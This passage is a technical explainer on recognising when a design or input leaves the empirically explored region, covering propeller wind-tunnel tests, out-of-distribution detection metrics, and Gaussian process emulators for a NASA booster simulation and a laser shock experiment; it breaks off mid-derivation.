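# Detecting when a design or input leaves the empirically explored region

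## What it means to leave tested ground, and how an alarm is scored

Nobody can test a machine, a material or a computer model under every condition it will meet, so engineers test it under some conditions and rely on it under others that seem close enough. The conditions the tests cover make up the *explored region*. Prediction inside that region is called *interpolation*, and prediction outside it is called *extrapolation*, which is usually riskier. Statisticians and engineers have built several tools meant to raise an alarm when a new design or input falls outside the region.

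The alarms matter most for systems that a computer has learned from examples, called *training data*. Such a system usually returns an answer for any input, and the answer looks much the same whether or not the input resembles any of the examples. Many of these systems also take hundreds or thousands of numbers as input (a small photograph is thousands of numbers), and with so many dimensions it is hard to say where the explored region ends. It is far less clear how reliable the alarms are with inputs this large than for a machine with a handful of adjustable features, which is the easier place to start.

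### Testing without a full theory

In 1916 William Durand, a professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, and his colleague Everett Lesley began testing model aircraft propellers in a small wind tunnel there. They had tested 125 by 1926 (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*), and aircraft designers used the resulting catalogue for many years. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, later made the work a case study in *parameter variation*. In this method, the experimenter systematically changes the quantities that define a design and its operating conditions and records the results, without needing a complete theory to explain them.

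The existing theory treated each slice of a propeller blade as a small wing, but it needed several corrections, and no accepted theory gave their size. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes how research engineers combine experiment and theory to find out how well a theory will work for designers. Durand and Lesley did this for 80 of their models in *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*. They left the corrections out, hoping the errors would follow a simple pattern, but the errors did not. The computed power coefficient (the power a propeller absorbs, in dimensionless form) differed from the measured one by 7.6% on average within the usual working range, and of 300 computed values, 153 were too low and 147 too high. That was good enough for rough estimates, but a designer who wanted a better number had to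 use the test results, and so had to know where the tests stopped.

For the first series in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, Durand chose three pitch ratios, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. (Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved like a screw through wood, and the pitch ratio is the pitch divided by the diameter.) The series included a model for every combination of these ratios with four two-way choices: uniform or varying pitch along the blade, a narrow or wide blade, a straight or curved outline, and a flat or hollowed driving face. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 models. A pitch ratio of 0.8 falls between tested values, while 1.2 is outside the tested range.

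The tests also covered a limited range of operating conditions. Durand's team ran each model from the speed at which it gave no thrust up to thrusts of 50 or 60 pounds, so the results did not cover a propeller braking the aircraft or one on a stationary aircraft. In 1918 Lesley extended the tests to both conditions, using 12 models for braking and 67 for the stationary case.

Whether a case counts as tested also depends on which variables the engineer uses to describe it. Durand worked an example with a propeller 8 feet across, turning 1,200 times a minute on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour. The models were 3 feet across and were tested in tunnel winds of roughly 20 to 40 miles per hour, so the example lies well outside the tests in both size and speed. But Durand plotted the results against the ratio of forward speed to the product of rotation rate and diameter. In the example that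 ratio is 0.66, which the tests did cover, and the chart gives a thrust of 347 pounds.

This works if propellers of the same shape behave alike whenever the ratio is the same. Durand and Lesley (1926) tested that assumption in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, using five full-size propellers flown on a VE-7 airplane in 1924. Efficiencies were close to those of the models, but thrust and absorbed power were 6 to 10% higher than the model tests had predicted. The change of coordinates had brought the full-size propeller into the explored region, but with an error of that size.

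### Four readings of "explored region"

Some assumption of this kind is always needed. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that a region without data holds no information, so any statistical guarantee there has to come from something added to the data. People also use "a region without data" in at least four senses.

The simplest definition of the tested region is a *box* that spans the lowest to the highest tested value of each input variable. A new point is inside if all its values fall within those limits. A stricter definition uses the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every test point. In two dimensions, it is shaped like a rubber band stretched around the points. The two regions are the same for Durand's grid because Durand tested every corner of the box. A box with five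 features has 32 corners, which is feasible to test, but one with twenty has more than a million. Nobody tests every corner for a system with thousands of inputs, and the hull has other difficulties at that scale.

On another reading, a point is inside the tested region if there are data nearby. This is roughly how Engelke and colleagues define interpolation, as prediction where the training data are dense enough. A gap in the middle of the data then counts as outside, although the box and the hull both include it. Someone still has to decide how near the data must be.

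The remaining definition of tested ground depends on the model as well as the data. A new point is inside the tested region if all versions of the model that fit the data equally well give the same prediction there, because the data then determine the model's prediction. If the predictions differ, the point is outside.

A made-up example shows how the four differ. Suppose a machine has two settings, and an engineer has always set both to the same value. The six test runs are at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (7, 7), (8, 8) and (9, 9), and the outputs are 12, 14, 16, 24, 26 and 28. The engineer fits a linear model, in which the output is a constant plus a multiple of each setting. The data fix the constant at 10 and the sum of the two multipliers at 2, but not how that sum divides between the settings.

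| New point | Box | Convex hull | Data nearby | Determined by the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | inside | inside | outside | inside |
| (8, 2) | inside | outside | outside | outside |
| (12, 12) | outside | outside | outside | inside |

At (8, 2) the model predicts 26 if only the first setting affects the result and 14 if only the second does, and both versions match all six runs perfectly. A check that each setting is within its tested range would still pass this point. At (12, 12) every version of the model predicts 34, although the point lies beyond anything the engineer has tried. That agreement is only as reliable as the assumption of a straight line. If the machine levels off at 10, the prediction is wrong, and the six runs could not have revealed this.

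Under this last interpretation, rigid models therefore have a large explored region and flexible models have a small one. Engelke and colleagues attribute neural networks' trouble with extrapolation to this flexibility. The networks assume almost nothing about how the data arose, which helps where data are plentiful but leaves their behaviour arbitrary elsewhere.

Industrial statisticians have long handled the problem by keeping simple models local. In the textbook chapter *Historical Perspective*, Robert Gramacy describes how they fit a plane or a gently curved surface to runs within a chosen study region, then move or refine the region in cautious steps. When the fitted surface peaks far outside the region, Gramacy takes that as a sign that the fit is poor or the region is in the wrong place (often both), and certainly not as the discovery of a distant optimum.

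Machine learning researchers more often talk about distributions than regions. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces new inputs, and an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Distribution shift and extrapolation overlap, but either can occur without the other. Engelke and colleagues are mostly interested in extrapolation to extreme values from an unchanged distribution, such as a river flood higher than any on record, which is bound to come eventually. If a clinic that used to see a few elderly patients starts to see mainly elderly ones, the distribution has shifted, but each new patient may closely resemble someone in the old records.

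### Three questions an alarm can answer

An alarm may concern whether an input is unlike the data, whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, or whether an interval contains the true value. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Predictions can be good for unfamiliar inputs and bad for familiar ones. The full-size propellers differed from the models in diameter and speed, but their predicted efficiencies came out close. The comparison with airfoil theory needed wind-tunnel tests of 48 blade sections. In comments that Durand and Lesley print, A. A. Merrill of the California Institute of Technology noted that the lift of the thicker sections often dropped suddenly at some angle within the tested range. A smooth curve through the neighbouring angles would miss such a drop, and no measure of distance from the data would detect it. An interval can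 also contain the true value simply because it is very wide, even when the prediction at its centre is poor.

Three families of tools address these questions. The first comes from computer simulation. An *emulator* is a fast statistical model fitted to the runs of a slow simulation. Gramacy's chapter explains that the standard choice is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. The variance typically grows as a new point moves away from the runs, and users read it as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. It is meant to capture *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having too little data, as opposed to noise in what is measured. More runs in the right place reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the noise. An *ensemble* is a cruder way to estimate the same uncertainty. The modeller trains several models with some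 variation, for instance from different random starting points, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. In the example of the two settings, an ensemble's members could disagree by 12 units or more at (8, 2), which is the right kind of warning, but at (12, 12) its linear members would all agree whether or not the machine levels off.

OOD detectors, the second family, address the likeness of inputs. A detector gives every input a score for strangeness and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For images and text the raw numbers are a poor guide to likeness (shift a photograph by a few pixels and nearly every number changes), so many detectors work in *feature space*, the internal numerical representation that a trained network gives its inputs. A common score there is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a data cloud, scaled by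 the cloud's spread in each direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new point, $\mu$ is the mean of the data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in each direction and how the variables move together. Suppose the data form a long ellipse, with a standard deviation of 3 along its length and 0.5 across it. A point 3 units from the centre along the length has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is unremarkable, but a point 3 units from the centre across the ellipse has a Mahalanobis distance of 6.

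The formula treats the data as a single cloud, and this can mislead. In the two-setting example the mean of the six runs is (5, 5), so the score there would be zero, the most familiar value possible, in the middle of a gap. (In fact the formula fails outright on those six runs. They have no spread at all across the diagonal, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and users have to add a little artificial spread first. The same happens whenever there are fewer data points than dimensions.)

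*Conformal prediction*, the third family, addresses the question about intervals. It uses any model's errors on examples held out of training to build prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate. Each set is an interval when the model predicts a number, or a list of candidate labels when it classifies. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the sets will then be large. The guarantee does require old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. A move to new ground will often break that condition, so a user who fears such a move cannot rely on the guarantee alone.

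### Scoring the alarms

Each of the three questions needs its own measure. For likeness, researchers compare the detector's scores on a set of familiar inputs and a set of novel ones. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random novel input as stranger than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two novel ones score 3 and 5. The detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers have to decide beforehand which inputs count as novel, and the AUROC depends on that choice.

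AUROC averages over all thresholds, but anyone using a detector must pick one. *FPR95* is the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. FPR stands for false positive rate, where "positive" means familiar. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

The natural way to test whether stated uncertainty identifies wrong predictions is to rank a set of predictions by that uncertainty, rank them again by their actual error, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means the uncertainty gives no indication of which predictions have larger errors. Because only the order counts, uncertainties that are all ten times too small get the same rank correlation as correct ones.

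Intervals are scored by *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. A set of 90% intervals should have coverage of about 90%, and the intervals should be narrow enough to be useful. Because coverage is an average, it can meet this target even when the intervals usually miss the true value on novel inputs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs are familiar and 100 are novel. If the intervals contain the true value for 891 of the familiar inputs and 9 of the novel ones, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage on the novel inputs is 9%.

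None of these scores gives the chance that a particular alarm is right, because that depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, and the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 60% of novel ones, so its FPR95 is 60%. It rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which makes 495 false alarms, and it rejects 40 of the novel ones. So 40 of the 535 alarms are right, or about 7.5%. The other 60 novel inputs are among the 9,465 inputs the detector accepts.

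If half of the 10,000 inputs were novel, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 2,250 alarms, and 2,000 of them, or 89%, would be correct. Its AUROC and FPR95 would not change. Researchers often test detectors on mixtures that contain far more novel inputs than a working system is likely to receive, so a user needs some estimate of the real share before deciding how much to trust an alarm.

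## A simulated rocket booster and its Gaussian process emulator

In the late 1990s, NASA engineers began using computers to do much of what Durand had done in a wind tunnel. They were designing the Langley Glide-Back Booster, a winged rocket booster that would glide back to Earth after use instead of dropping into the ocean. Nobody had built one, and a wind tunnel cannot easily recreate re-entry into the atmosphere, so the engineers simulated the air flow around it. They varied three inputs: speed, angle of attack (how far the nose points above the direction of travel) and side-slip angle (how far it points to one side). Each run produced six outputs: lift, drag, side-force, pitch, yaw and roll.

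One run of the simulator took 5 to 20 hours. The first experiment had 3,167 runs on hand-made grids, according to *Four Motivating Datasets*, another chapter of Gramacy's textbook. *Bayesian Treed Gaussian Process Models with an Application to Computer Modeling* (Gramacy and Lee, 2007), which analyses a version with 3,041 runs, describes how the grids grew. The engineers started with a coarse grid over the whole region of interest, from Mach 0 to Mach 6 and angles of attack from −5 to 30 degrees. The coarse results looked most complicated at Mach 1, the speed of sound, so the engineers added two finer grids mainly around it. Lift rises to a sharp ridge at Mach 1 when the angle of attack is large. At higher speeds it mostly changes slowly.

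Even thousands of runs leave gaps, and the engineers needed values there. If some of the stabilizing rockets failed, the booster might re-enter at an unplanned speed and angle, and the engineers would have to work out its new path. They also wanted to know how far to trust each value, so they used an emulator.

The method was about ten years old by then. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, proposed treating the output of a slow program as one draw from a random process. The program always returns the same output for the same input, so the probabilities describe uncertainty about its output at inputs that haven't been run. Currin, Mitchell and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to the Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, reached much the same model through Bayesian reasoning. Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989), in *Designs for Computer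 Experiments*, addressed the related problem of choosing which inputs to run.

### The mean and the variance

The model represents the output at an input $x$ as $Y(x) = \mu + Z(x)$, where $\mu$ is an overall average and $Z(x)$ is a random deviation with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Deviations at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, and the correlation fades as the inputs move apart. In the standard version, the correlation depends only on the gap between the inputs, not on their location, which makes the model *stationary*.

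Suppose $n$ runs have returned the outputs $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)^\top$. A reasonable prediction at a new point is $\mu$ plus a weighted sum of the runs' deviations from $\mu$. Call the list of weights $w$. The expected squared error of this prediction is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 - 2\,w^\top r + w^\top R\,w\right),$$

where $r$ lists the correlations between the new point and each of the runs, and $R$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of correlations among the runs themselves. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $Rw = r$, so the best weights are $w = R^{-1}r$. Putting them back in gives the emulator's mean and variance:

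$$\hat{y}(x) = \mu + r^\top R^{-1}(y - \mu\mathbf{1}), \qquad s^2(x) = \sigma^2\left(1 - r^\top R^{-1} r\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $r^\top R^{-1} r$ is the share of the original uncertainty that the runs remove. This share is larger when the new point is strongly correlated with the runs. The factor $R^{-1}$ corrects for overlap among the runs, since two runs close together provide little more information than one.

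This derivation needs only means and correlations. If the process is also Gaussian, the output at the new point has a normal distribution with this mean and variance, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Gramacy's chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* derives the same formulas from the standard rule for conditioning one part of a multivariate normal distribution on another.

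The variance is zero at points where the program has already run and grows between them. Far from all the runs, $r$ shrinks to zero, so the prediction returns to $\mu$ and the variance levels off at $\sigma^2$. After that, the variance no longer indicates how far a point is from the data. Because $\sigma^2$ is estimated from how much the outputs varied inside the explored region, even the maximum variance is too small if the output varies much more outside it.

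### How near is near enough

In an emulator, the length-scale $\ell$ sets how close a new point must be to a simulator run to count as explored. A common choice for the correlation between the outputs at two points a distance $h$ apart is $\exp(-h^2/2\ell^2)$. With several input variables, the modeller usually gives each its own length-scale, because a change of one unit of Mach number isn't comparable to a change of one degree.

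Take a program with one input and two runs, at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and ask about $x = 2$. With $\ell = 0.5$ the correlation between the two runs is $e^{-2} = 0.135$. The new point has a correlation of 0.135 with the nearer run and 0.0003 with the farther one. Then

$$r^\top R^{-1} r = \frac{0.0003^2 + 0.135^2 - 2(0.135)(0.0003)(0.135)}{1 - 0.135^2} \approx 0.02,$$

and the variance is $0.98\sigma^2$, almost what it would be without any runs. With $\ell = 2$ the runs have a correlation of 0.882 with each other, the correlations with the new point are 0.882 and 0.607, and the same formula gives a variance of $0.09\sigma^2$. An engineer who rejects every prediction whose variance exceeds half of $\sigma^2$ would reject $x = 2$ in the first case and accept it in the second. The runs and the new point are the same in both.

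Modellers seldom choose the length-scale themselves. They usually fit it by *maximum likelihood*, which means searching for the settings that make the observed outputs most probable. For a Gaussian process the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

$$-\frac{n}{2}\log\sigma^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log|R| - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}(y-\mu\mathbf{1})^\top R^{-1}(y-\mu\mathbf{1}).$$

The last term is strongly negative when the outputs are unlikely under the assumed correlations, for instance when two close inputs gave very different outputs even though $\ell$ is long. The first two terms lower the score of settings that would have made almost any outputs plausible. The determinant $|R|$ is largest when the runs are uncorrelated, so an emulator with a very short length-scale gets a lower score even if it fits a smooth set of outputs.

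Let the two runs have returned 1 and 2, take $\mu$ to be zero, and fit $\sigma^2$ afresh for each length-scale. The best length-scale is then about 1.5:

| Length-scale | Likelihood relative to the best | Prediction at x = 2 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 1.49 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.36 | 0.54 |

These settings fit the outputs almost equally well, but their predictions at $x = 2$ are very different. The emulator continues the upward trend under the long length-scales and falls back towards the average under the short one. Maximum likelihood picks the middle row, and the variance formula then treats 1.5 as known. This leaves out the uncertainty about $\ell$, so the variance tends to be too small when there are few runs for each setting to be fitted.

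A fully Bayesian treatment averages over the plausible settings instead. In *Analysis Methods for Computer Experiments*, Chen, Loeppky and colleagues (2016) made a limited comparison of the two approaches, which was inconclusive. They mainly compared prediction accuracy, but the case for averaging is strongest outside the region the runs cover, where accuracy is hardest to check.

Unlucky spacing can harm an emulator more than a shortage of runs. A program that computes $\sin(2\pi x)$, run at $x = 0$, 1, 2 and 3, returns zero every time. The fitted $\sigma^2$ is then zero, and so is the emulator's variance at every other input, although the true output varies between −1 and 1 in each gap. Averaging over length-scales would not reveal the oscillation, which would require a run between the integers.

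The same mistake occurs when the output is smooth where the simulator was run and rough elsewhere. Maximum likelihood then gives a long length-scale, which makes the emulator's variance small in the rough part too.

### The ridge at the speed of sound

Once $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and the length-scales are fixed, the variance depends only on where the runs lie, because the outputs $y$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. For example, the variance beside a run near Mach 1 is the same whether the run's lift equals the value predicted from neighbouring runs or is far from it.

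Refitting the settings lets surprising outputs affect the variance, but in a stationary model it changes the variance across the whole input space. The sharp ridge pulls the length-scale for speed down and $\sigma^2$ up, while the gentle supersonic region pulls them the other way. The compromise makes the intervals too wide at high speeds and too narrow at the ridge. The hand-made grids make this worse. The engineers put most of their extra runs near Mach 1 because the behaviour there was difficult, but a stationary emulator assigns its lowest variance there because that is where the runs are densest.

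(Random error in the simulator adds a further complication. Its solver started from random values and sometimes settled on a wrong answer that passed the automatic check. Lift has an isolated spike at low speed and high angle of attack that the NASA engineers attributed to such a false convergence. Gramacy and Lee therefore added a *nugget*, a small noise term, to the model so that the emulator could smooth over bad runs instead of passing through every one.)

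Gramacy and Lee addressed this with the *treed Gaussian process*. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes by splitting on one input at a time, for example separating speeds above Mach 1.1 from those below. Each box gets its own Gaussian process with its own linear trend, variance, length-scales and nugget, fitted only to the runs in that box, except that a shared prior loosely links the trends. The length-scale can then be short in a steep subsonic region and long in a gentle supersonic one.

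The fitting procedure determines where the cuts go by making small random changes to the tree, such as adding a cut, removing one or moving one to a neighbouring value. It accepts or rejects each change according to how well the new tree fits the outputs and how probable that tree is under the prior. The prior makes deep trees less likely. At the default settings, the whole space has a probability of 0.5 of being cut, and each of the two resulting boxes has a probability of $0.5 \times 2^{-2} = 0.125$ of being cut again.

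The final prediction is an average over thousands of trees. A single tree's surface can jump at its cuts, but the average is smooth unless the data support a jump. Where the trees disagree about the location of a cut, their predictions differ and the variance rises. The treed model can therefore show high uncertainty near a change of behaviour, which the stationary variance cannot do.

*GP Fidelity and Scale*, a later chapter of Gramacy's book, compares the stationary and treed emulators on a simple function of two inputs that varies in one quarter of the space and is flat in the rest. The runs are somewhat denser in the quarter where the function varies. The stationary emulator's variance follows the spacing of the runs. The treed emulator's variance is higher in that quarter despite the extra runs, mainly because the length-scale fitted there is shorter and the nugget is larger.

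The most probable tree for the booster's gridded runs had many cuts near Mach 1. Gramacy and Lee tested the fit by *cross-validation*, splitting the runs into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine. The 90% intervals contained 96% of the held-out lifts, so they were slightly too wide. The variance was high where the engineers suspected false convergence. It was also high near Mach 1 at the larger side-slip angles, but not especially high there at zero side-slip, because that part of the ridge had so many runs.

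This works only when there are runs on both sides of a change. Gramacy and Lee require a minimum number of runs in every box and choose each cut from input values that occur in the data, so the model cannot create a separate region where nobody has run the simulator. At side-slip level 3, for example, the runs covered only Mach 1.2 to 2.2, and a plot of them shows no ridge. A treed emulator fitted to that level alone would have had no evidence of a ridge at Mach 1.

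Extra flexibility does not always help. Chen and colleagues also tried a composite of two Gaussian processes, another way to handle functions whose behaviour seems to vary from place to place, and found no evidence of a practical gain in accuracy on their test programs. Cutting the input space into boxes suits the booster because its physics changes at a nearly fixed value of a single input. A boundary that ran diagonally across speed and angle would need a staircase of cuts, leaving fewer runs in each box.

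### Choosing 780 runs by their uncertainty

A variance that differs from region to region can also help to choose the next run. Gramacy and Lee (2008), in *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments*, consider two rules. The simpler one runs the simulator wherever the predictive standard deviation is largest. The other looks for the run that would most reduce the average variance over the whole input space. For a stationary emulator without a nugget, a new run at $c$ would reduce the variance at another point $x$ by

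$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\left[R(c,x) - r(c)^\top R^{-1} r(x)\right]^2}{1 - r(c)^\top R^{-1} r(c)},$$

where $R(c,x)$ is the correlation between the two points. The numerator measures how much $c$ and $x$ still have in common after the existing runs have had their effect. There is no output in this formula, which is convenient here: the modeller can calculate the benefit of a run before spending 20 hours on it. The treed version applies the same kind of formula within each box and averages the results over many trees.

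They chose the second rule for the booster because the noise in its simulated output varied across the input space, and the simpler rule can keep adding runs where the output is merely noisy.

They then connected the method to NASA's Columbia supercomputer. The experiment began with 30 well-spread runs. In each round, the program refitted the treed emulators, one for each of the six outputs, and proposed 100 well-spaced candidates from a grid of 37,909 possible settings. It ranked the candidates by how much each was expected to reduce the variance, pooled over the six outputs. Up to ten simulations could run at once, so the program had to choose new runs before earlier ones had finished, and it used the emulators' predictions in place of the missing results.

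The experiment ended with 780 runs. Most were near Mach 1, where they were densest at large angles of attack, and few were above Mach 2. The procedure found the region that the engineers had earlier picked out by eye, and used less than a quarter as many runs. This compares only the number of runs. NASA also improved the solver between the two experiments, and Gramacy and Lee do not report how accurate emulators built from the two sets of runs would be on a common test.

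Their artificial examples do measure accuracy. On the function that is flat in three quarters of its space, they chose 55 of 75 runs adaptively and made all the final predictions with the full treed model. The best version had a root-mean-square error of 0.0035 when a treed Gaussian process guided the choice of runs, and 0.035 when a stationary process did. The gain was much smaller on a function of six inputs, two of them irrelevant. There, spreading out all 800 runs in advance gave an average error of 0.036, and choosing half of them adaptively reduced it to 0.032 or 0.029, depending on how the fitting started. Six inputs is still few, and Gaussian processes with hundreds of inputs face other difficulties.

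Researchers still use the booster to test new emulators. *Active Learning via Heteroskedastic Rational Kriging* (2025) starts from 30 runs, adds 40 adaptively, and reports lower error and better intervals than an ordinary stationary emulator over ten repetitions. But the "true" lift values in that test are treed Gaussian process predictions at 37,908 points, so the test measures agreement with an earlier emulator that only approximates the simulator.

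Adaptive sampling also stays within the region it starts with. The engineers fixed the range of speeds and angles beforehand, and every candidate lay inside it. The variance helped them find sparsely sampled or difficult places within that range, but they did not use it to decide whether the range was large enough.

### Checking the emulator, and where the checks stop

If the variance is to serve as an alarm, someone should check that it has about the right size. Leonardo Bastos and Anthony O'Hagan published what became the usual set of checks for deterministic simulators in 2009. The modeller runs the simulator at some new inputs, the *validation set*, and compares the results with the emulator's predictions. (The comparison is with the simulator and not with a real booster, which may behave differently from both.)

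The basic quantity is the *standardized error*, the actual output minus the predicted one, divided by the predicted standard deviation:

$$e_i = \frac{y_i^* - \hat{y}(x_i^*)}{s(x_i^*)}.$$

The asterisks mark validation runs. If the emulator is sound, about 95% of these errors should lie between −2 and 2. Many errors outside that range suggest that the variance is too small, and errors that are nearly all close to zero suggest that it is too large. Plotting the errors against each input also helps, because a cluster of large errors near Mach 1 would suggest a change of behaviour that the emulator does not capture, even if about 95% of all the errors were within the range.

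Standardized errors consider each run by itself, but errors at neighbouring inputs should resemble each other. Bastos and O'Hagan therefore also calculate a Mahalanobis distance over the whole validation set. The formula is the one that OOD detectors apply to inputs, but here it measures how strange the prediction errors are as a group:

$$D^2 = (y^* - \hat{y}^*)^\top V^{-1} (y^* - \hat{y}^*),$$

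where $V$ is the covariance matrix that the emulator predicts for the validation outputs. If the settings are correct, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of validation runs.

Suppose the errors of two neighbouring validation runs should have a correlation of 0.9. If both standardized errors are 1.5, $D^2$ is about 2.4, close to the expected value of 2. If one is 1.5 and the other is −1.5, $D^2$ is 45, which would almost never happen by chance. Although neither error is alarming alone, together they mean that the output changes much faster between the two points than the emulator allows. A likely cause is a length-scale that is too long.

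The checks can miss a bad emulator when the simulator is noisy. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (Baker, Challenor and Eames, 2019) describes an emulator fitted to a wavy function with random noise. The emulator modelled the waves as noise, so its intervals were wide enough to cover its errors. With 50 validation runs, the usual plots of the errors showed nothing clearly wrong. Baker and colleagues then split the same number of runs into five repeats at each of ten inputs, and checked the predicted mean and the predicted noise separately. Two of the ten averages fell outside their 95% intervals, one of them by a margin that should occur about once in a thousand cases. Nine of the ten noise estimates were too high. This weakness is relevant to the booster because its solver was not perfectly repeatable either.

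One successful check is also weak evidence that a method works in general. Chen and colleagues fitted the same kind of emulator to an eight-input function using two different sets of 27 runs. The second set was the first with its columns relabelled, so the two were equally well spread by the usual criteria. On 10,000 test points, the normalized error was 0.141 for one set and 0.073 for the other.

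A more basic limitation is that validation runs usually come from the same region as the original runs, as they necessarily did in the booster's cross-validation. A held-out run typically had neighbours one grid step away in several directions, so its prediction depended mostly on them. Far from the runs, the prediction depends on $\mu$, the trend and the length-scale, which matter little close to the runs. Two emulators can therefore have almost the same validation scores inside the region but make very different predictions outside it.

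Suppose NASA had run the simulator only above Mach 1.2. *Hierarchical-Hyperplane Kernels for Actively Learning Gaussian Process Models of Nonstationary Systems* (2023) describes the high-speed part of the lift surface as almost linear, so the fitted length-scale for speed would probably be long. Validation runs above Mach 1.2 would produce reasonable standardized errors and an ordinary $D^2$. But the emulator would extend the almost linear surface down through Mach 1 with a small variance, as in the two-run example with $\ell = 2$, and miss the ridge. A treed model would do the same because it would have no subsonic runs from which to form a second region.

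More validation runs above Mach 1.2 would not expose the error, because a simulator with a ridge at Mach 1 and one without it could return identical outputs at every supersonic input. They would then produce the same emulator and the same validation scores. Withholding a whole band of speeds is a harder test than withholding scattered runs, because the emulator has to predict without close neighbours. It would have been a good test of the booster's emulator, since the engineers had runs on both sides of Mach 1. But this test needs simulator runs in the withheld band, so it can only measure extrapolation into regions someone has already explored.

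## A laser shock experiment and the gap between simulator and reality

NASA's engineers could compare their booster emulator only with the simulator, but the University of Michigan's Center for Radiative Shock Hydrodynamics (CRASH) also had a real experiment. From 2008 to 2014, its physicists and statisticians studied *radiative shocks*, shock waves so fast and hot that radiation carries most of the energy. These shocks occur in exploding stars and are hard to simulate because the program has to follow the gas and the radiation together.

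The experiment used the Omega laser at the University of Rochester. Ten laser beams delivered about 3.8 kilojoules in one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) to a beryllium disk 20 microns thick. This launched a shock at about 200 kilometres per second into a narrow plastic tube of xenon gas. An X-ray image taken nanoseconds later showed how far the shock had travelled, and this distance was the main quantity the team tried to predict.

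According to the Center for Radiative Shock Hydrodynamics' *CRASH Final Report* (2014), the team aimed to predict results in a region where nobody had yet done the experiment. They would compare the simulator with shocks in round tubes, then predict shocks in an oval tube whose long axis was about twice its short one.

### Two explored regions

Gramacy, Bingham and colleagues (2014), in *Calibrating a large computer experiment simulating radiative shock hydrodynamics*, combined 20 measurements from round tubes with 26,458 simulated cases. (Many of these cases are the same run entered under several combinations of laser energy and a scale factor.) The simulations and the physical tests covered different ranges:

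| Input | Simulations | Physical tests | Planned oval-tube experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio (long axis ÷ short axis) | 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tube diameter (microns) | 575 to 1,150 | 575 and 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Xenon pressure (atmospheres) | 0.852 to 1.46 | 1.032 to 1.311 | 1.15 |
| Observation time (nanoseconds) | 5 to 27 | 13 to 28 | 26 |

The planned experiment is inside the simulated range for all four inputs, but its aspect ratio is outside the range of the physical experiments. Some physical measurements are also outside the simulated range, because they were taken at 28 nanoseconds and the simulations stopped at 27.

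The simulations include oval tubes, so the emulator's variance can be small for oval tubes even though nobody has measured a shock in one. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, calls this variance *code uncertainty* because it is uncertainty about what the program would return. The difference between the program's output and reality is the *model discrepancy*. Further runs of the program reduce code uncertainty but don't measure the discrepancy.

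The 20 physical tests also provide little information about how the simulator's error depends on anything other than observation time. In *Four Motivating Datasets*, Gramacy fits a straight line to the test results and finds that observation time alone accounts for 97% of the variation in shock location.

### Learning the simulator's error

The standard way to combine the two kinds of data comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, published in 2001. They write a physical measurement as

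$$y^F(x) = y^M(x, u^*) + b(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ lists the conditions of the experiment, $y^M$ is the simulator's output, $b(x)$ is the discrepancy and $\varepsilon$ is random measurement noise. $u$ stands for settings in the program that nobody can set in the laboratory, and $u^*$ is their best value. CRASH had two such settings. One limits how much heat electrons carry between neighbouring cells of the simulation. The other scales down the laser energy, because the team expected the simulated shocks to travel too far otherwise. Adjusting such settings to match physical data is called *calibration*.

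Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate all the unknowns together. Gramacy and colleagues had so many simulations that this was too slow, so they first fitted the emulator to the simulations alone. Then, for each of many values of $u$, they predicted the 20 measurements with the emulator, subtracted the predictions from the measured values, and fitted a second Gaussian process with a noise term to the differences. They kept the value of $u$ that made the measurements most probable. The energy scale factor came out between 0.75 and 0.8, but the data hardly constrained the electron setting.

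With $\hat{u}$ as the chosen value, the prediction and its variance at new conditions are

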